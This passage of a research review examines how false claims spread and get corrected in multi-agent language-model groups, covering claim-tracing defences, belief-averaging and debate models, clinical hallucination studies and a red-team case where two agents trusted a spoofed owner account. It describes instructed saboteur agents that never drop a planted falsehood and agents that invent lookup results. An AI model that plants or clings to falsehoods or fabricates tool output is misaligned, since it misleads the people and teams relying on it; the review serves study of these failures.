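The team also had external verification during its recovery, because Self-collaboration uses a compiler to make sure that its code runs. The compiler clearly wasn't enough alone, since the team also had it when its score fell to 43.3. The Challenger and the Inspector must therefore have contributed a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show how much they would have achieved without the compiler.

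The defences barely changed the score in the clean run, which had no planted error, so they didn't work by making the team better at programming in general. The agents could apparently already recognise the planted mistakes, as one would expect if these were slips that an honest agent wouldn't make. Without the defences, each agent did its own part of the work and let the mistakes through.

*From Spark to Fire* tested a more elaborate defence, in which a program between the agents splits each message into single claims and records where each one came from. The program forwards claims that follow from confirmed ones and sends claims that contradict them back to the sender. It treats any other claim as uncertain, and what happens next depends on the setting. The strict setting looks up every uncertain claim in a knowledge base the researchers built, and GPT-4o-mini judges the result. The balanced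 setting looks up only the uncertain claims of influential agents, such as the hub of a star. The fastest setting skips the lookup and forwards uncertain claims with a label.

The final result was free of the planted error in 94% of runs with the strict setting, 93% with the balanced one and 89% with the fastest. These are averages over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim. The lowest rate was 58.3%, for LangGraph with the fastest setting and the claim presented as policy. The strict setting used nearly three times as much text per usable result as the fastest.

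The strict and balanced settings rely on external verification. The fastest setting does almost as well without lookups, but the description doesn't fully explain how. The program can reject a claim only if it contradicts a confirmed one, and it isn't clear how the first claims are confirmed without lookups. Labels alone probably weren't responsible, because when the researchers kept the strict setting's checks but stopped the program from blocking or returning claims, only 3.1% of runs were free of the error, about the same as with no defence (2.2%). Some trusted information must have come from outside the conversation, perhaps from the task itself.

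The agents in these tests also had outside sources, since their tasks required them to load a dataset, use a calculator or look up a fact in Wikipedia. Without a defence, they still passed on the error in most runs where the claim sounded authoritative. Access to a source helps only if an agent uses it to check the planted claim.

The researchers also had each agent review and revise its own message before sending it, without the claim-tracing program. On average, this left 32% of final results free of the error. When the false claim was presented as policy or a security warning, the share was between 0.8% and 19.2%, depending on the framework. Self-review did far worse than the Challenger and the Inspector did in the coding team, although the tasks and planted errors were too different for a direct comparison. This may be because self-review relies on an agent that has already accepted the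 claim and built on it, while the Challenger and the Inspector give the review to an agent that hasn't yet used the claim.

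## Mathematical models of spread and recovery

The escape rates for the financial-report pipeline describe what happened to errors in one system. Researchers can use mathematical models to study cases that nobody has run. They assume a rule for how agents change their minds and calculate what a group following it would do, so the accuracy of the results depends on the accuracy of the rule.

### Averaging beliefs

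Suppose each agent's belief in a planted error is a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The carrier stays at 1, and three honest agents start at 0. In every round, each honest agent adopts the mean of all four beliefs, including its own. Its belief goes from 0 to 0.25, then to 0.44 and 0.58. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to the carrier:

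belief after t rounds = 1 − 0.75ᵗ

After ten rounds the three honest agents' belief has reached 0.94, and it tends to 1 because one agent never changes its own.

Now suppose each honest agent puts 20% of the weight on its initial belief of 0 and 80% on the group's mean. The group settles at the belief x that another round would leave unchanged:

x = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (3x + 1)/4, which gives x = 0.5.

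Other small changes to the example also matter a great deal.

| Version | Where the honest agents settle |
|---|---|
| Carrier never moves | 1 |
| Carrier never moves, honest agents keep 5% weight on their initial belief | 0.83 |
| Carrier never moves, honest agents keep 20% weight | 0.5 |
| Carrier never moves, and one honest agent never moves either | 0.5 for the other two |
| Carrier averages like everyone else | 0.25 |

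The result is therefore mostly due to the fact that the carrier never changes its mind. A sincere carrier, which can change its mind, would do much less damage under this rule.

The result also depends on agents seeing each other's exact beliefs. If they see only answers, and an honest agent rejects the claim whenever its belief is below 0.5, each round has three answers against the claim and one for it. The mean is then always 0.25, and no honest agent adopts the error. Real messages fall between these cases, since they contain an answer and often some sign of how confident the agent is.

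Language models depart from the rule in other ways. The rule gives a bare "2015" as much weight as a careful argument, and it counts a claim again each time the carrier repeats it. In every version in the table, the honest agents' belief in the error also never falls, whereas real groups sometimes adopt an error and later drop it.

Nobody has tested this exact example on language models, but the fully connected network in *NetSafe* allows a rough comparison. With one carrier among six agents, simple averaging would move the honest agents from 0 to above 0.5 after four updates. The honest agents in *NetSafe* were still 80.4% accurate after ten rounds, so they probably gave their own knowledge considerable weight.

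### Why debate may not change the average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, used a different rule to explain why debate often does no better than a vote. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The agent picks an answer at random, with probabilities equal to these shares. It then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

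Suppose three agents each have a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 0.6. On average, 1.8 of the three answers in the next round will be right. Each agent adds these to its weights, and its expected belief becomes

(6 + 1.8) / (10 + 3) = 0.6.

Belief still changes within individual debates. It rises to 0.69 if all three agents answer correctly and falls to 0.46 if all three answer wrongly. These changes cancel out on average, so belief is what mathematicians call a martingale. A majority vote does better than a single agent because it combines several answers, but under this rule discussion does not change the average belief.

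The general version shows what the result depends on. Let W be an agent's total weight, p its belief in the right answer, n the number of answers it reads, and q the average belief of the agents that wrote them. Then

expected new belief = (W × p + n × q) / (W + n).

This equals p only if q equals p, meaning the agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. The condition holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when three agents are arranged in a line and the outer two can't read each other, because their beliefs diverge after the first round.

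An instructed carrier also violates the condition. If one is added to the example above, each honest agent reads four answers, of which 1.8 are still right on average. Its expected belief falls to 7.8/14, or 0.56, after one round and to 0.41 after ten. If the carrier is instead sincere, starting with a weight of 10 on the wrong answer but updating like the others, the whole group's average belief starts at 0.45 and is expected to stay there. The unchanged-expectation result therefore describes a clean run, and doesn't imply that a group will maintain its average belief when one agent never gives up a false claim.

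Choi and colleagues tested the prediction on groups of five Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B agents, without planting errors. They describe average accuracy as essentially flat, which fits some of their results better than others. Between the first and fifth rounds, the Qwen agents' accuracy stayed at 80.2% on medical questions and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on commonsense questions, but fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on school maths and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The formal logic score fell in every round, which looks more like a steady loss than random movement around a constant.

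They also ran a more direct test on the formal logic questions, repeating the next round five times from the same starting point. Average accuracy differed from the previous round's by only 0.5 to 2.3 points. However, the agents in this test formed a ring and read only their neighbours, and the theorem's condition can fail in that arrangement.

Flat averages are weak evidence for the rule. If the starting majority usually decides the outcome, as Hu found, debate moves agents towards the right answer on some questions and away from it on others. The average can stay flat even while beliefs change on almost every question.

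The theorem suggests that debate needs something to favour right answers. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from changing a right answer, the Qwen groups' average score after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. They also tried two methods that don't use the key. Groups scored 75.2% when agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, and 75.8% when agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. A plain vote on the starting answers scored 76.9%, so these two methods undid most of the harm from debating. Following the majority should help when only one agent holds the planted error, but it would also preserve the error if most agents already agreed on it.

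Whether debate scores higher than voting depends on how a program extracts the answers. On school maths, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an older extraction method. With a fixed answer format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

### Changing an answer without correcting it

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) uses two parameters to describe how an agent can replace one wrong answer with another. The detection rate is the share of responses in which an agent changes the answer it received or gave before. The miscorrection rate is the share of those changes that end in a wrong answer.

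To estimate them, a program extracts the answer from each response, compares it with the previous one and checks both against the answer key. The program counts any change as a detection, although the agent may have recalculated, answered at random or just changed the format rather than found a mistake. In a check of 30 cases, a human annotator agreed with the program on 73.3%, and on 93.3% after problems with unreadable answers were resolved.

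Suppose an honest agent has adopted a planted error. In each round it has a 20% chance of changing its answer, and 80% of its changes end in a wrong answer. Its chance of reaching the right answer in any round is only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If it keeps the right answer once it finds it, then after four rounds:

- the chance that it has changed its answer at least once is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴)
- the chance that it has found the right answer is 15% (1 − 0.96⁴).

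The group can therefore seem to notice the error repeatedly and still finish with a wrong answer. In the treasure-chest problem, where the right total is 595, an agent might replace a planted 560 with 575. Tracking only the planted number would miss that the total is still wrong.

Nilayam and colleagues estimated the two rates on maths and science questions, both for debates and for single models reviewing their own work. The table shows some of the debates, each with three agents and five rounds.

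| Model and questions | Answers changed | Changes ending wrong | Accuracy, first → last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, school maths | 11.9% | 93.7% | 42.0% → 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1, competition maths | 21.0% | 84.2% | 36.7% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1, hard science | 8.4% | 66.9% | 66.4% → 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard science | 1.7% | 53.4% | 68.6% → 74.1% |

In all 14 combinations analysed, more than half of the changes ended in a wrong answer. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were bad at correcting themselves. The science questions have four options, so an agent that gave up a wrong option and picked one of the other three at random would still be wrong 67% of the time, almost exactly the rate for GPT-4.1.

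The researchers also predict that more rounds or more agents can't raise expected accuracy as long as most changes lead to a wrong answer. That doesn't follow, because accuracy depends on how many wrong answers become right and how many right ones become wrong, and a change from one wrong answer to another affects neither number. GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points on competition maths even though 84% of its changes led to a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that majority voting explains much of this gain, which came mostly in the first revision.

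They report that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer. If so, almost no change could have lowered an agent's accuracy, which fits poorly with the 9-point fall for the small Llama model.

These experiments had no planted errors, but the later saboteur debates with Llama-3.1-70B provided a partial test. They suggest that a saboteur affects how often agents change their answers more than how well they choose new ones.

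### Corrections that arrive too late

A correction can also do harm if it responds to an error that the group has already reduced. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models this by treating each agent's error as a number that can be positive or negative, such as an estimate too high or too low. Discussion pulls agents towards their neighbours, and a verifier pushes them towards the truth. But the verifier needs time to read a claim and find evidence, so it responds to the error from several rounds earlier.

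If agents influence one another equally in both directions, the equations for the whole group split into separate copies of one simple equation:

next error = a × current error − β × error d rounds earlier

Here a is the share of an error that remains after a round of discussion, β is the strength of the correction, and d is the delay. Suppose a is 1, so discussion removes none of the error, the delay is two rounds, and an agent has held an error of 1 for some time. With a correction strength of 0.3, the error goes 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.11, −0.23, −0.26 and then shrinks towards zero. With a strength of 0.8, the error goes 1, 0.2, −0.6, −1.4, −1.56, −1.08, 0.04, 1.29, 2.15, and the swings keep growing. In the second case, the verifier is still responding to the earlier error of 1 when the error is down to 0.2, so it pushes the agent past the truth.

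The strongest correction that avoids growing swings gets smaller as the delay increases. When discussion removes almost none of the error, the limit is

β < 2 × sin(π / (4d + 2)).

| Delay in rounds | Limit on correction strength |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.28 |

The model's grounded members, agents that have verified evidence and always hold the truth, can raise this limit. They pull the rest of the group towards the truth during discussion, which lowers *a*. If discussion halves the error each round, the limit for a two-round delay rises from 0.62 to 0.78. For a one-round delay, it stays at 1.

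This benefit assumes that agents read one another's messages immediately. If those messages are also two rounds late, the pull of the discussion plus the correction must stay below 0.62, so a stronger pull from grounded members means the correction must be weaker.

A group without grounded members can still recover if the verifier's signal is based on the truth. A group with neither grounded members nor external verification has no source of correction. Discussion can remove the agents' disagreements, but any error they share stays the same from one round to the next. If a faulty agent keeps pushing in one direction, the shared error grows. If the carrier holds a fixed position, the others end up there, as in the averaging example. The group can therefore settle on a wrong answer and stay there.

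An honest agent that knows the fact from training and refuses to give it up would act as a grounded member. This corresponds to the version of the averaging example in which one honest agent never changes its value and the others settle at 0.5 instead of 1.

Itkin tested the delay prediction on real agents by imposing the correction rule. A program calculated each correction from the known answer, and Itkin prompted the agents to follow it and their peers without using outside knowledge. The correction strength was 0.5, well below the stability limit of 2 with no delay but above the limit of 0.28 with a five-round delay. With no delay, estimates swung clearly to both sides of the truth in 0 to 4% of runs across models. With the five-round delay, they did so in 96 to 100% of runs for five models and 58% for the sixth, Mistral-Nemo-12B. This confirms that agents can carry out an unstable rule,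 but it doesn't show that ordinary reviewers behave this way.

A second experiment used a more natural verifier, another copy of the agents' own model that read a reference text and wrote its own verdicts. Three agents answered 400 factual questions alongside four fixed peers that were always wrong. The results don't show whether a five-round delay made errors fluctuate more or less, mostly because the agents often declined to answer. With the delay, the share of right answers was 1.5 percentage points higher on one set of questions and 1.0 points higher on the other, but both differences could be due to chance.

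The June version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) claimed that grounded factual answering eliminates the oscillation, on the grounds that a factual error can't fall below zero and so a correction can't overshoot. The September revision narrows this claim because it fails when something keeps pushing the group towards error. In one example, the error cycles through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1 indefinitely without going below zero. A carrier that repeats its claim every round could supply that push.

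### Hiding suspect messages

A group might avoid late corrections by removing wrong messages before anyone reads them. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, base their argument for this on an assumed link between the errors in one round and those in the next. An agent answering alone is right with probability p. After it reads the group's previous messages, k of which are wrong, it is right with probability

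e^(−αk)

where α measures how easily wrong messages mislead it. The paper's theorem uses this to set bounds on how often a two-round debate ends with a right majority. For three agents, the exact values are easy to calculate. With α = 0.5, they are:

| Wrong messages in round 1 | Chance that each agent is right in round 2 | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 61% | 66% |
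| 2 | 37% | 31% |
| 3 | 22% | 13% |

If each agent alone is right 70% of the time, the debate ends with the correct answer 69% of the time, compared with 78% for a vote on the starting answers. When two messages are wrong, hiding one of them would raise the chance of a correct majority from 31% to 66%. Under the model's assumption, removing wrong messages always helps.

The comparison with voting depends on α, which Tian and colleagues never estimate. With α = 0.25, the same three agents would end with the right answer 87% of the time, more often than by voting. Tian and colleagues, however, argue from their bounds that voting is the ideal case of debate.

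Under this assumption, right messages also don't help the agent. If a filter hid every message, k would be 0 and the formula would predict that the agent is always right, but the same agent alone is right only 70% of the time. The formula probably also exaggerates the effect of additional wrong messages. If α matched the effect of one wrong peer in Hussain and Nielbo's exam-question tests, the formula would predict that four wrong peers overturn 38% of right answers, but the measured rate was 22.8%.

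The researchers tried two filters, neither of which checks messages against an outside source. In one, the agents label each message as right, wrong or uncertain, and the group hides the ones labelled wrong. The other keeps only the message with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. The labelling filter worked worse on harder questions, where the group most needed help. Qwen2.5-7B's labels caught every wrong message in about 71% of cases on school maths but only about 7% on a much harder exam set.

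The tests on real agents compared three-agent, two-round debates with and without the filters, and the gains were small and mixed. With Qwen2.5-7B, labelling raised accuracy by 0.6 points on the exam questions and 1.2 on hard maths but lowered it by 2.8 on school maths. Each figure is an average over five samples of 100 questions, and scores varied by several points between samples, so these differences may be due to chance. The perplexity filter helped more with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on hard maths, raising accuracy from 71.2% to 80.2%. Voting on six separate answers, as many as the debate generated, scored 82.0%.

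These debates contained only the models' own errors. A planted error could be harder to filter because its carrier can state it fluently and confidently. If the carrier's message had the lowest perplexity, the filter would leave only that false message visible.

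## Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors are a useful test only if groups treat them much as they treat their own mistakes, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. In most planted-error experiments, one agent starts with the false claim and the others don't, so the others can object. When a model makes a mistake unprompted, every copy of it may make the same mistake, leaving no agent to object.

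Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly. If each copy has a separate 30% chance of failing on any question, three copies will all be wrong only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If every copy instead gives the same answer to each question, right or wrong, three copies will all be wrong 30% of the time and will never disagree. An experimenter who asks one copy each question once will get about the same score in both cases.

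Real models fall somewhere in between. Even when Batra and colleagues kept three copies apart, the copies were equivalent to only about two independent voters, and the test excluded mistakes that all three shared from the start.

Yu and colleagues came closest to measuring how much more harm an error does when agents share it. They gave factual errors to groups of Qwen agents answering questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy fell by an average of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input received it. With the shared error, one arrangement of Qwen2.5-14B agents fell from 38% to 8%. A mistake that all the copies learned in training could be worse still, because the agents in this experiment may have known the right fact, and copies that had learned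 the mistake would not.

Unlike an error that an agent was told to state, a model's own mistake comes with the reasoning that produced it, in a style its copies share, and the model may sound unsure. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's stated track record influenced agents' answers more than professional titles did, so a usually reliable agent that makes a rare mistake may be more persuasive than a planted "expert".

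Real faults also arise in places where experimenters rarely plant them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) classifies the faults in failed agent runs. In the largest class (42%), an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup it never performed. In ten runs, the trouble began when a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that answered never saw the real question. Kong and colleagues knew which agent had gone wrong and how because they had inserted the errors themselves, whereas somebody has to work that out from the transcript when the error is real.

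### Hallucinations in clinical reasoning

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) measured errors that models made without anyone planting them. They used 200 items for each of three tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries. Each of four models worked alone and in three kinds of group made up only of copies of itself.

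In the panel, three specialists answered separately, and a moderator kept only conclusions that at least two supported. In the debate, three agents exchanged answers over two rounds before another agent wrote the final answer. In the hierarchy, three agents answered, three more improved on those answers, and a seventh combined the results.

The researchers scored the written reasoning as well as the answer. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, split the reasoning into single claims and checked each one against the patient's documents or, for the exam questions, against an official explanation and a collection of medical texts. The hallucination rate is the average share of claims that failed this check. These labels are hard to assign, and two of the researchers agreed on only 64% of the exam claims they both labelled. However, the judge's labels matched theirs at least as well as their labels matched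 each other.

Four models, three kinds of group and three tasks gave 36 comparisons between a group and a single agent. Only 12 showed a clear difference. Four of these were decreases in hallucination, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and eight were increases, all with the other three models. Chance alone would produce about two clear differences in 36 comparisons, and would be unlikely to produce such a consistent split between models. On the exam questions, GPT-5.4-mini's hallucination rate was 15.3% alone and 13.1 to 14.3% in groups. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had a rate of 29.7% alone and 32.5 to 35.1% in groups, with the highest rate in debate.

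Groups scored higher than single agents on the tasks themselves in 23 of the 36 comparisons. A group can therefore choose more right answers while giving worse reasons for them, which matters to a doctor who acts on those reasons.

The panel's moderator was told to drop anything that only one specialist said. This rule should remove most errors that only one specialist makes, but it can't remove a mistake that two copies of the model share. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the panel slightly reduced the share of exam claims that a reference refuted, from 5.6% to 4.9%, but the share that no reference could confirm or refute rose from 14.7% to 17.4%. Some of those claims may be true, since the references don't cover everything.

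Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't help either, with only one of 12 comparisons showing a clear change. Replacing the agent that wrote the final answer had a much larger effect. In the hierarchy, Llama agents had a refuted-claim rate of 14.8% on the exam questions. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer from the same Llama drafts, the rate was 4.4%, almost the same as its 4.2% when working alone. The final agent also saw the original question, so GPT-5.4-mini may have answered it without using the drafts. The rate was also low, at 3.1%, when a Llama agent wrote the final answer from GPT-5.4-mini's drafts.

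### Finding an error and repairing it

Jang and colleagues then tested whether each model could use a list of its own errors. When the judge had flagged statements in a single-agent answer, they gave the same model the item again with those statements attached. For the exam questions, they also added the passage that a false claim contradicted, or a note that the references offered no support. The model did not see the rest of its earlier reasoning.

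The table compares the average effect of working in a group with the average effect of receiving this list, in percentage points of hallucination.

| Model | Working in a group | Seeing its flagged errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.7 | +0.3 |

GPT-5.4-mini cut its share of refuted exam claims from 4.2% to 2.0%, while Llama showed no clear improvement on any type of error. Llama could remove errors but kept making new ones. On the discharge-note questions, the researchers showed it 17 pairs of contradictory claims, and 6 remained after it rewrote those answers. Its rewrites of answers with other kinds of error contained 19 new pairs, so it finished with 25 pairs.

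The four models rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The researchers suggest that groups help a model that can revise its own work. But a stronger model could also be better at both, and four models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The experiment probably overstates how much the list helped. The researchers re-ran only the answers with flagged errors and counted the rest as unchanged. A second attempt would avoid some errors even without the list, and the answers that weren't re-run had no chance to pick up new ones. The re-runs also used no randomness, unlike the originals. A re-run without the list would show how much of the improvement came from these differences, but the researchers don't describe one. Llama's failure to improve is more striking because the bias favours improvement.

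Repairing a flagged error is easier than finding one unaided because the flag shows that something is wrong and where. Jang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues, who found that models often couldn't find reasoning errors but could correct them when given the location. A reviewer without that information has to judge every claim, most of which are true.

Suppose an answer contains 25 claims, one of them false, which is close to GPT-5.4-mini's rate of refuted claims. A reviewer that questions 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones will question an average of 0.8 false claims and 2.4 true ones, so three quarters of its objections will be mistaken. A group that acts on all of them may do more harm than good. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent that wrote the answer, its chance of noticing the false claim may be well below 80%, because whatever made the claim seem plausible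 to the writer will probably affect the reviewer too.

The flagged list is therefore external verification, and a closed group has to do the harder part itself. Planted errors can make that part look easier than it is if the agents wouldn't have made those errors themselves.

### Short debates and long ones

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* covers unplanted errors in groups of three, five or seven agents, mostly running on open models such as Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In most non-coding tasks, a debate ended as soon as all the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose the answer.

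Of these debates, 24.3% ended after one round and 36.7% lasted five or more. The researchers also broke down the outcomes by length.

| Length | Ended right, of all debates | Ended wrong, of all debates | Share that ended right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 21.8% | 4.7% | 82% |
| More than one round | 34.1% | 39.4% | 46% |

(These outcomes put one-round debates at 26.5% of the total instead of 24.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

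Longer debates produced 61% of the right answers and 89% of the wrong ones. Both figures result largely from the stopping rule, which let a debate continue only if the agents disagreed. A debate that ended after one round had no disagreement to resolve and therefore no chance to recover from an error. Disagreement is more likely on hard questions, so the low success rate of long debates is poor evidence that extra rounds do harm.

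The 4.7% in the table are shared errors, where every agent gave the same wrong answer before reading anyone else's. Because the agents agreed, the rule then ended the debate. *SLMJury* (2026) describes a similar rule, under which agreement ended debates between three copies of Qwen3-4B. When the copies disagreed, peers with wrong answers swayed the agent that had the right one in 35 to 40% of cases.

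The researchers also found that, across six datasets, the first majority was right in 38.7% of debates and the final answer in 55.8%. About a third of the debates that began with a wrong majority ended with the right answer, while 9% of those that began with a right majority ended with a wrong answer. If these figures cover the same debates as the table, as their nearly identical final accuracy suggests, only about one in eleven of the long debates that ended wrong began with a right majority, and the rest began with a wrong one.

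This is a better record than many debate experiments report. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), for example, found that accuracy often fell over successive rounds even when most agents did well alone. But MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, inflates the recoveries. The first majority there was right only 7% of the time, far worse than guessing, while the final answer was right 63% of the time. In about half of those debates, at least one agent gave no usable answer at some point, so many of these groups may have been late to answer rather than wrong. In a simple average of the other five datasets, about a quarter of wrong majorities recovered.

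On two datasets of questions that require several documents to answer, giving agents access to outside evidence lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the group from three agents to seven made no clear difference. Larger groups were also more likely to drop a correct answer held by a minority, which happened in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven.

The agents' confidence was a weak guide to whether a debate would end with the right answer, and discussion made it weaker. The published averages imply that agents' initial confidence was about 79 out of 100 in debates that ended wrong and 88 in debates that ended right. By the last round the averages were 89 and 93, so the lower confidence that could have warned of a wrong answer had mostly disappeared. A planted error would give no such warning if the agent carrying it always sounded certain.

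The researchers conclude that successful and failed debates differ mainly in whether agents recover from mistakes. They found reasoning errors in 35% of each, but recovery failures in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. However, the model that labelled the failed debates was given the outcome, while the one that labelled the successful debates was not. A debate that ends with a wrong answer is also almost certain to be labelled a failure to recover.

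### Two agents with the same bad check

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks probing AI agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and control of their own machines. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes how two of these agents, Doug and Mira, reinforced each other's mistaken belief. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord chat accounts.

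Both agents correctly rejected the email. But they confirmed their view by asking Andy's Discord account, and an impostor in control of that account would have given the same reassurance. The researcher had planted the story about the impostor, but nobody planted the agents' mistaken belief that a reply from the account settled the matter. The agents also compared notes, and one described their agreement as "good redundancy", but it added no protection because both relied on the same account.

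This case report shows that agreement between two agents isn't always an independent check. It can't establish how often such failures happen, which Shapira and colleagues weren't trying to estimate. A count of the published cases would be misleading, because the participants were looking for weaknesses and the researchers didn't document every unsuccessful attempt.

There was also no control without Mira, so Doug might have made the same circular check and felt just as sure of it alone. The transcript is consistent with the agents strengthening each other's confidence, but they may merely have shared a mistake. The same two agents also provided a case of the opposite kind. Mira had moved a file at a researcher's request, and Doug, which had refused an identical request, warned that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira then said it would refuse in future. One case in each direction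 doesn't show which is more common.

### Do planted errors behave like real ones?

Tests with and without planted errors both indicate that a group needs at least one member with the right answer, and that a lone error often does limited damage. When one agent received a planted error, the loss was 2 to 4 points. Similarly, in the logic-puzzle debates of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, which had no planted errors, agents that started in a majority with the right answer ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Both kinds of test also suggest that access to outside evidence helps more than adding agents.

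Most planted-error tests measure whether agents with the right answer give it up. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) classified 100 failed debates by hand, none with a planted error. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In 17, the right answer came up but the final step didn't select it. That leaves at most 18 in which a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus, and some of those were debates that deteriorated through repetition or formatting problems. A group could therefore do well in a planted-error test and still be prone to reinforcing wrong assumptions, the most common failure in this sample.

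The evidence on checking also conflicts. In one coding team, checking agents restored over 90% of the score lost to planted errors, but the clinical groups, which also reviewed one another's work, increased hallucination for three of four models. Planting alone may not explain the difference, because the coding team had a compiler and the tasks were very different. Still, a group can probably correct a single planted error more easily than a mistake all its members share. An agent that is told to make a false claim and never gives it up can bias the result the other way.

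A matched comparison would have to separate these differences. An experimenter could choose questions that a model gets right in about half its attempts, and save both right and wrong answers with their reasoning. In one group, an agent would start from its own wrong answer. In the other, the agent would start from a right answer, but the experimenter would replace its message with the same wrong text. The other agents would read identical messages in the first round, so any later difference would have to come from how the agent that started with the error, or had its message replaced, behaved. Further runs could change the wording of the error or the number of agents that start with it, while keeping everything else the same.

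Both groups would need the same fixed number of rounds, and scorers who don't know where the error came from. The clean run also needs to be checked for errors. In the holiday-planning experiment that *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* re-scores, the booking agent's background material named the wrong airport even in the runs without planted errors.

*SSCBench* (2026), which tests single agents that use tools, adds two requirements for planted errors. The agent must first solve the task without the error, and the researchers must record whether contradicting evidence reaches the agent before it relies on the false fact. Recording this would also work for errors that models make on their own, but requiring success on the clean task would exclude many of the questions that produce those errors. The comparison therefore has to use questions that the model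 only sometimes gets wrong.

This method can't cover mistakes that a model makes every time. No copy would start with the right answer, so there would be no honest agent to compare with the carrier. Experimenters can imitate such a mistake by giving every agent the same false passage on a question the model can answer correctly, as Yu and colleagues did with their shared input. However, the agents may still remember the right answer.
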